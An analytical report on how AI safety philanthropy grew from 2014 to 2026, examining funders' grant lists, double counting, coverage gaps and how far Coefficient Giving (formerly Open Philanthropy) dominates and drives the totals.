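Companies do publish some grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grantees who received more than $5 million in total. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started the fund in 2023 with just over $10 million. Its members spend far more than this on their own staff.

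The UK government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that led to the AI Security Institute. This is more than the three main philanthropic funders gave that year, but it wasn't for 2023 alone and covered regulation and diplomacy as well as research. The grant lists record philanthropy, so company and government money belongs on separate lines. A chart of philanthropy can reasonably omit both as long as it isn't labeled as total spending on AI safety.

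### Which gaps bias the trend

A gap that stays the same share of the total makes every year too low by the same proportion and leaves growth unchanged. Let *c* be the share of all funding that the included lists capture. The growth an analyst measures is

measured growth = true growth × (c in the later year / c in the earlier year).

If the lists captured 80% of funding in one year and 60% in a later year, funding that really quadrupled would appear to triple.

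Coverage is probably falling. Coefficient Giving's own AI totals, SFF, and the LTFF with its successor add up to about $387 million for 2025 and an expected $1.07 billion for 2026, which is 2.8 times as much. Manifund's estimates for Longview, Macroscopic (a Swiss foundation), AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences and its own platform total $121 million for 2025. Its 2026 figures for funders outside the lists, including newer ones such as the OpenAI Foundation, total $784 million. With these funders included, the growth factor is 3.6, and the share of funding captured by the first three sources falls from 76% in 2025 to 58% in 2026.

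The $784 million could be far too high, because many of the 2026 figures are targets and a few million dollars overlap. The conclusion holds if the outside funders give only about $334 million in 2026. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, and if Astralis gave all of its first $30 million in 2025, the outside funders would need to give about $417 million. Half of the $784 million is $392 million, which falls between these two thresholds, so if the outside funders gave that much, it would be unclear which way the bias ran.

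The gap may widen further. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 post about a public database of funding opportunities, predicts billions of dollars of new money for AI safety, some of it from employees of AI companies. If those employees give directly or through advisers, their donations may never appear in a funder's list. The post also asks funders to use the database, so its writers have a reason to predict a lot of money.

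Missing early records bias the trend the other way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute together spent $1.75 million in 2014, but none of the four lists has an AI safety grant that early, so a chart that starts from zero in 2014 exaggerates the early growth.

Coefficient Giving's list would also understate growth if the grants it never publishes grew faster than the rest, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

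### Combined estimates from 2017 to 2026

Five easily found attempts to combine the records measure different things. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a repost of an article from the Centre for Effective Altruism, adds up recipients' budgets. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) starts from Open Philanthropy's grants. McAleese adds up several funders' lists. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website records individual donations. *Announcing Trace* introduces Manifund's database, which combines most of these sources.

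| Estimate | Scope | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Nonprofit, university and company work on risks from superintelligence, 2014 to 2017 | Adds recipients' budgets in the year of the work | $1.75m, $3.28m, $6.56m, then a forecast of $10.5m | Many budgets are guesses |
| 80,000 Hours | Donors in the effective altruism movement, 2019 | Averages Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017 to 2019 and adds a guess for others | $40m | Depends heavily on two large grants |
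| McAleese | Major AI safety funds, 2014 to 2024 | Adds grant lists by award year, without Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF | Average rise of about $13m a year | Leaves out companies, universities and small funds |
| Donations List Website | Individuals and foundations, many causes | Records each donation with donor, recipient and cause | No single AI safety total | Irregular updates and inconsistent cause labels |
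| Trace | More than 800 funders, mainly AI safety | Combines public lists, tax returns and estimates | $2.8bn in August 2026, $3.5bn in November | Lump estimates for funders that don't report |

The 2017 estimate avoids most double counting by counting money where the final recipient spends it. Oxford's Strategic AI Research Centre, for example, received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI, and the estimate counts it once, under Oxford. The estimate assumes that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It counts each company researcher at about $300,000, so, according to the article, measured funding can rise about tenfold for the same person's work when a researcher moves from a nonprofit to a company.

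McAleese gives the article's 2017 total as about $9 million, but the article's own chart shows $10.5 million. About $1 million of the difference probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The article's writer included an assumed $1 million for it only in the charts that break spending down by type.

Two sources can agree by coincidence, as they do for 2016. The 2017 article puts spending across the whole field at $6.56 million that year, and the early version of McAleese's series has the same total. But McAleese's total covers only one funder's awards, and $5.56 million of it is the five-year grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The 2017 article counts only about $50,000 for that center in 2016, because the center had barely started work.

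80,000 Hours made its estimate in early 2020 and published it in August 2021. It averaged three years of Open Philanthropy's grants to smooth out large awards. It also guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to work on the long-term future and on the effective altruism movement, and divided that sum among causes based on its impressions. The early tally's figures for 2017 to 2019 average $37.1 million, which suggests that only about $3 million of the $40 million estimate came from other AI donors.

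The OpenAI and Georgetown grants account for $85 million of the $111 million in those three years. Without them, the average falls to $8.8 million, and the estimate for 2019 would be about $12 million. If the first two estimates are joined, funding appears to almost quadruple, from $10.5 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019. If the two large grants are excluded, it hardly grew. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, which is wide enough to fit either result.

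McAleese's average rise of $13 million a year is less informative than it sounds. If it is the mean of the year-to-year changes, the years in between cancel out, leaving

average rise = (last year − first year) / number of years between them.

On a chart from 2014 to 2024, every $10 million missing from 2024 lowers the average annual increase by $1 million, while an error in 2020 has no effect on it. The 2023 post and the January 2025 update both give an average increase of about $13 million. The update added data and changed the totals, so McAleese may not have recalculated the average. His chart also puts LTFF grants since 2017 too low, at about $20 million. EA Funds' payout chart implies nearly $33 million by the end of 2024.

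### Tracing money with Trace and the Donations List Website

The Donations List Website is more useful for tracing money than for calculating a yearly total. Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* describes a search for indirect flows from Open Philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The search included finding organizations that had received Open Philanthropy money and also donated to the institute, and finding individual donors who worked for organizations that Open Philanthropy funded.

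An analyst should subtract transfers of the first kind if the sum includes both donors, but keep transfers of the second kind. Someone who donates part of a salary has already done the work that the original grant paid for, so the grant and the donation each supported something. This will matter more if employees at grant-funded labs give away larger sums.

The site also compares the money that the charity evaluator GiveWell claims to have influenced with the donations that donors and recipients reported. The same comparison would be useful for Longview. An analyst could add up the grants that recipients attribute to its advice and see how much of the $60 million remains unexplained.

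Trace is the broadest of the five. At launch it covered more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Between August and November 2026, its total rose by $0.7 billion, or 25%, while the number of grants rose by about 400, or 9%. The added money averages about $1.75 million per added grant, almost three times the average at launch. Some of the increase could be new giving, and some could come from adding old grants, revising estimates or changing labels. The date of the earliest grant also changed, from 2003 to 2007. Anyone who quotes a Trace total should give the date they downloaded it.

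Manifund compiles Trace's data from 23 sources, several of which cover the same grants. Trace uses both SFF's list and Tallinn's own record of his donations, and both FLI's grants page and its tax returns. The Donations List Website, another source, includes Open Philanthropy's grants, which are also in Coefficient Giving's list. The subtraction rule for regranting doesn't catch these overlaps because they are duplicate rows for one payment. An analyst has to match rows by funder, recipient, amount and approximate date, and keep one row per payment.

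Trace's estimates for private funders are uncertain for a different reason. Trace estimates that AISTOF gave $47 million across all years but itemizes only 9% of that, and the fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million. A rough estimate is better than counting AISTOF as zero. But the yearly amounts for such a funder are partly guesses about its growth, so they shouldn't count as evidence that funding grew.

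Trace is free to download, and its rows name both funder and recipient, so an analyst can apply the whole procedure to it. The analyst first removes duplicate rows, then lists every name that appears as both funder and recipient, allowing for variants such as "EA Funds" and "Effective Altruism Funds". If a listed organization mainly regrants, like the LTFF, the analyst removes the grants it received. If it mainly does its own work, like BlueDot, the analyst removes the grants it made. Estimated amounts should go in a separate column so that readers can see the total with and without them.

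## How the largest funder shapes the total

Even without double counting, the combined total rises and falls mostly with one funder. The table lists the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin, in order of how much Manifund expects them to give in 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own projection |
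| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; it was finalizing more than $130m in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | blank | 100 | Its plan for the year |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Recommendations, nearly all published |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its expected first round |
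| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, scaled to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | blank | 10 | A German investor's pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations so far, scaled to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly the LTFF's remaining money |
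| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

FLI isn't in the table. Its $7.08 million would have put it seventh in 2025, just ahead of Manifund itself.

A funder's *share* is its own giving divided by everyone's. Coefficient Giving's share is 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026, so the field seems to have become much less dependent on it within a year. The table can't support that conclusion on its own, for several reasons:

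- Coefficient's two figures have different scopes. Using its own total of $351 million for 2025 lowers its share that year to 69%.
- Astralis has a blank for 2025. If it gave away all of its first $30 million that year, Coefficient's share was also 69%.
- Some money appears in two rows, such as Coefficient's support for BlueDot.
- Most of the 2025 column is a record, and most of the 2026 column is a plan. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of the 2026 total. If they gave half of that, Coefficient's share would be 65%.

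Coefficient's share is much higher, at 78%, if we count only what funders had reported by early November. Coefficient had committed at least $512 million by the end of August, and SFF, Astralis, BlueDot, Manifund and the LTFF had reported about $141 million. The 78% figure is too high, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation have presumably given something this year but have published no list of it. The true share for 2026 probably lies between 54% and 78%, so it may not have fallen.

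Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. Manifund's table gives 1.8 funders for 2025. For 2026, it gives 3.0, with 13 funders, if every plan in the table comes true.

### The curve without one funder

A share describes a single year. To find out who made the total grow, an analyst can divide each funder's increase by the previous year's total:

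contribution of *f* = (G_f(y) − G_f(y−1)) / T(y−1).

A funder's contribution to the growth of total funding equals its earlier share of the total multiplied by its own growth rate, and the contributions of all funders add up to the total's growth rate. In Manifund's table, Coefficient provided 72% of the money in 2025 and its funding then grew by 144%, so it contributed 104 percentage points. The other funders contributed 123 points, for total growth of 227%.

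An analyst can also recompute the curve without the largest funder, as in the next table, which covers the years with usable figures. The rows for 2022 to 2023 use McAleese's estimates. In the other three-funder rows, Coefficient's and SFF's figures are their own totals. The LTFF's 2024 figure is $5.5 million, the middle of Manifund's range. The table skips 2023 to 2024 because the definition of Coefficient's figure changes between those years.

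| Years and funders | Coefficient's change | Others' change | Total growth | Growth without Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023, with SFF and the LTFF | −$27m | +$22m | −6% | +186% |
| 2022 to 2023, also with the FTX Future Fund | −$27m | −$10m | −31% | −22% |
| 2024 to 2025, with SFF and the LTFF | +$183m | −$10m | +81% | −22% |
| 2025 to 2026, with SFF and the LTFF's successor | +$649m | +$32m | +176% | +88% |
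| 2025 to 2026, Manifund's full table | +$591m | +$695m | +227% | +442% |

In two of the five rows, the total moved in the opposite direction from the total without Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy). In 2023, a rise at SFF offset most of a large fall at Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the total rose 81% although the other two funders gave less than the year before. Their decline depends on counting the grants of SFF's Initiative Committee; without those grants, the other funders' giving grew by 22%. Either way, nearly all of the growth that year came from Coefficient.

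The last row is surprising because growth is faster without the dominant funder. Four funders, again the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, account for $560 million of the $695 million increase, and two of them start from zero or a blank. A chart that excluded Coefficient would therefore reflect four funders' plans instead of one funder's decisions. Manifund found that Longview had already removed its target from its site.

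### A few large decisions

A few decisions account for most of the change in Coefficient Giving's own total. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. If it reaches $1 billion for the year, the other eleven months will average about $59 million, twice the monthly average for 2025. In that case, the 2026 total without August would be about a third smaller but still higher than the 2025 total.

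The $160 million for Resolution is more than the $157 million that all the other funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. Adding the grants to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's institute brings the total for four decisions to at least $308 million, or 31% of the year's projected funding. By comparison, the four largest of the 88 grants in SFF's 2025 round made up 20% of that round's funding.

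Single grants caused spikes in the series in earlier years, such as the grants to OpenAI in 2017 and Georgetown in 2019, but large grants used to be rare. Before 2026, Coefficient made at least five catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million, including two to Georgetown and one each to OpenAI, FAR.AI and BlueDot. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants of that size are from 2026, so it must have made at least six in the first eight months of that year.

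Coefficient's share of grants is much smaller than its share of dollars. Among the five funders in Manifund's table with both a dollar total and a count of grants or funded projects for 2025, Coefficient made 45% of the grants (232 of 511) and gave 89% of the money. In 2026 BlueDot would be the largest funder by count, with about 1,250 grants compared with the 88 on Coefficient's public lists, although its grants were worth only 3% as much.

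Grant counts are also unreliable. Coefficient reports that its technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the public list for the entire Navigating Transformative AI Fund, including policy grants, has 189 rows. Some rows must combine several grants, or some grants must be missing.

Medians are useful because a single large grant barely affects them. The median recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was about $240,000, and the mean was $390,000. Adding Resolution's $160 million as an 89th recommendation would raise the mean to about $2.2 million and the median only to $251,000. A chart of medians would therefore show what a typical recipient gets, which a chart of totals doesn't. But the median doesn't depend on the number of recipients, so it wouldn't change if the field doubled and the typical grant stayed the same.

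### Why the pace changed

According to McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving fell from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023, but the funder had not lost interest. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that a chaotic couple of years had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on catastrophic risks.

Staff shortages are a more likely cause. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then the only grantmaker who worked mainly on technical AI safety, wrote that all of Open Philanthropy's AI teams were quite understaffed. Berger listed hiring more aggressively for catastrophic risks among the lessons of 2023. Open Philanthropy also stepped back from one of its funding channels that year by replacing its direct support for the LTFF with a temporary match.

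The shortage lasted into 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research that year and that this was "too slow". One reason he gave was that the funder had struggled to hire senior people and had failed to find an outside expert to run the program. The other was that it had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. No one at the organization was clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft, even though the funder had long thought it important.

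In 2025 a new technical team led by Peter Favaloro opened a call for proposals, initially for at least $40 million, with an approval process changed to make it faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. (The outside tally's total for 2023 is also $46 million, by coincidence.) If these sums are part of the funder's wider totals of $168 million and $351 million, technical research accounts for $111 million of the $183 million increase (61%). Security and fieldbuilding also grew, by 59%, but most of the increase came from one team, mainly through one call for proposals.

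The same letter shows that the pace was hard to predict, even for the person in charge. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to create new organizations takes far more staff time per dollar at first than giving more to existing ones. He preferred long-term growth to a quick increase if the two conflicted. Six months later the funder was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

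Coefficient's September post gives several reasons for the speed:

- **AI timelines.** Many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and so had the head of the funder's AI and biosecurity grantmaking. Berger had changed his mind too. He wrote in March that he used to doubt the importance of AI risk work, and that for years he had half expected AI progress to slow down.
- **New donors.** The funder expects much more philanthropic money to arrive. Since organizations need time to hire and plan, it thinks that money received today is worth more than money in two years.
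- **Faster approvals.** A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Tsimerman's $10 million went through 12 days after the first conversation.
- **Bigger requests.** Grantmakers encouraged strong recipients to ask for more, including for computing and for higher salaries.

In March 2025, Berger still considered it an open question whether Open Philanthropy should advise its donor, Good Ventures, to spend much faster on AI risks. A year later, he described Good Ventures as eager to speed up its giving.

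Coefficient says staff time is still the main limit, but hiring explains little of the growth. Its staff grew about 45%, from nearly 150 at the end of 2024 to 217 in the autumn of 2026, while its projected AI commitments for 2026 are almost six times those of 2024. The staff numbers cover every cause, and the AI teams may have grown faster, but most of the increase in commitments must have come from more money per staff member. That fits with shorter investigations and much larger grants.

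The second reason on the list could also distort the totals for later years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects new donors to include people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, interviewed Berger about the same prospect. If Coefficient is giving early so that organizations are ready for this money, some of its 2026 commitments would otherwise have come in 2027 or later. A lower total in 2027 would then be weak evidence that Coefficient had lost interest.

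### One donor in several lists

SFF's 2026 total includes a large contribution from Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, so it does not independently confirm that funding jumped. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) announced its plans, it named Tallinn as the funder and estimated $20 million to $40 million for all the year's rounds. The main round alone reached $63.13 million, up $28.8 million on 2025. Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of it, slightly more than the whole increase.

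Removing Coefficient from the total does not remove all of Moskovitz's money, because he also gave to SFF. In the three-funder comparison for 2025 to 2026, the total without Coefficient grew by 88%. Removing Moskovitz's part of the SFF round as well reduces that growth to 8%. SFF and Coefficient rose together largely because of his giving, so SFF's rise is poor evidence that other people were becoming more concerned about AI.

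Tallinn's flat contribution to SFF may understate his own giving. He also conditionally offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If that money was paid out, his two contributions add up to $44.1 million, 28% more than his SFF round in 2025. Moskovitz planned to give Lightcone Commons about $5 million in the same round, and $10 million over its first year if the program went well. Lightcone Commons is a new platform with its own name and evaluators, but it also depends partly on the two donors behind SFF. The LTFF similarly relied on Open Philanthropy in 2022.

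A grant from one funder can also release money from another. SFF's 2025 round included a $719,000 matching pledge to FAR.AI, which FAR.AI could claim only by raising outside donations. Around the same time, FAR.AI received $28.7 million from Coefficient. If SFF counted that as outside money, it would have been more than enough to claim the full pledge.

Coefficient also directs other donors' money, which made up about 15% of what it raised or directed across all causes in 2024 and about 20% in 2025. According to Berger, the old grants database generally left out grants that the funder had advised other donors to make. The database could therefore understate the influence of Coefficient's staff and overstate how much Coefficient depends on one couple's fortune.

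An analyst can record both the organization that chose each grant and the donor who paid for it, then compute shares by either one. SFF's 2026 rows make this possible because they list each donor's part separately. The shares by donor are the better ones for estimating what would happen if one person stopped giving.

### Did the field grow, or did one funder change its mind?

A jump in the curve has two obvious explanations. The field may have grown and offered more good projects, or a large funder may have decided to give more to a field that had changed little. A simple equation shows where each would appear. If *N* is the number of applications, *a* the share approved and *g* the average grant, then

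T = N × a × g.

Suppose a funder receives 400 applications in one year and funds 80 of them. If it receives 800 the next year and funds 160, the field has probably grown. If it instead receives 400 again and funds 160, either the funder lowered its standards or the applications improved. Average grant size is harder to interpret, since a larger grant can mean a bigger team, a longer term, or higher pay for the same people.

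Coefficient publishes neither the number of applications it receives nor the share it approves, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Some of it suggests that the field has grown. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) describes three rounds as a Recommender for SFF. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and saw even more in 2025, many of them growing beyond what the round could support. He warns that he had too little time for serious investigation, but unlike most accounts, his impression covers the same job at the same funder over four years.

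Applications and funding have also moved in opposite directions, as they did at the LTFF in 2023. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications that year, and in July Wentworth wrote that alignment grantmakers had recently gone from lacking good projects to lacking money.

Small projects remained short of money in 2026, even in the months when total funding was rising fastest. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai distributed its first $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although reviewers had endorsed 91. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, about 1% of Resolution's grant. Reviewers give up nothing by endorsing a project, so some of the 58 might have been rejected after closer study. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small program for research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in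 its first round.

If good projects multiplied in 2025, several other funders should have given more too. Longview more than doubled its AI giving, but SFF and the LTFF together gave about the same or somewhat less. Most funders in Manifund's table plan to give more in 2026, which is consistent with a growing field but also with a common cause, such as AI progress that alarmed many donors at once.

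The timing suggests that the funder drove the changes in total funding. Berger's view that 2024 giving was too slow implies that Open Philanthropy was passing over good projects, so the 2025 jump was partly catching up. In 2026 the largest grant went to an organization that didn't exist in the spring, but the field can't have changed enough between March and August to explain why Coefficient went from expecting possibly modest growth to committing a year's worth of money in one month.

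But a funder can't commit $70 million to a research lab unless the lab can plausibly use it. Redwood Research and Epoch AI had years of work behind them, much of it paid for by the same funder. Most plausibly, the field's capacity grew fairly steadily from 2022, and Coefficient's decisions set the timing and size of the jumps in funding. Some of the 2026 increase also went into computing and salaries, so research will grow less than funding.

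Coefficient could settle much of this by publishing, for each open call, how many applications it received, how many it judged good enough to fund, and how many it funded. It would also need to note when its standards or approval process changed.

### Arguments about concentration

The best argument for a dominant funder is its record of early bets. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some Stanford students' side project, which became MATS. Few other philanthropists would have considered such a proposal then. The first cohort had five fellows. According to Berger, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. By MATS's own count, over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

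A funder that feels responsible for a whole problem can also notice that an organization is missing and find someone to start it. Berger thinks many of his organization's best grants came about this way. A funder that only compares the applications it receives would miss these opportunities.

Berger also says this approach can lead to what he calls the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder starts to believe it has all the answers and treats recipients almost as subcontractors. Funding anything that clears a fixed standard of cost-effectiveness leaves more room for recipients who know their area better than the funder does. He wants to keep some of both approaches and doesn't claim to have found the right balance.

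Smaller funders also can't make up the shortfall when the largest one misjudges a research area or fails to fill a job, as the slow year of 2024 illustrates. If Open Philanthropy had given as much to technical research that year as it did in 2025, the field would have received $111 million more. SFF and the LTFF together gave less than half that amount to everything they funded.

Some funders have tried to reduce this dependence. SFF designed its matching pledges partly to diversify funding and make recipients more independent. Astralis says no single donor dominates its pool. Lightcone Commons lets donors share evaluators and split the cost of projects they agree on, though its opening round relied on familiar donors. Coefficient is itself recruiting other donors, but if its staff advise them all, the same grantmakers will still choose where the money goes.

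If Coefficient halved its AI giving in 2027 and every other funder gave what it is expected to give in 2026, total giving by the funders in Manifund's table would fall by 27%. The combined giving of just Coefficient, SFF and the Transformative AI Fund would fall by 47%. Both estimates assume that Moskovitz would keep giving to SFF, which he might not do if the cut were his decision.
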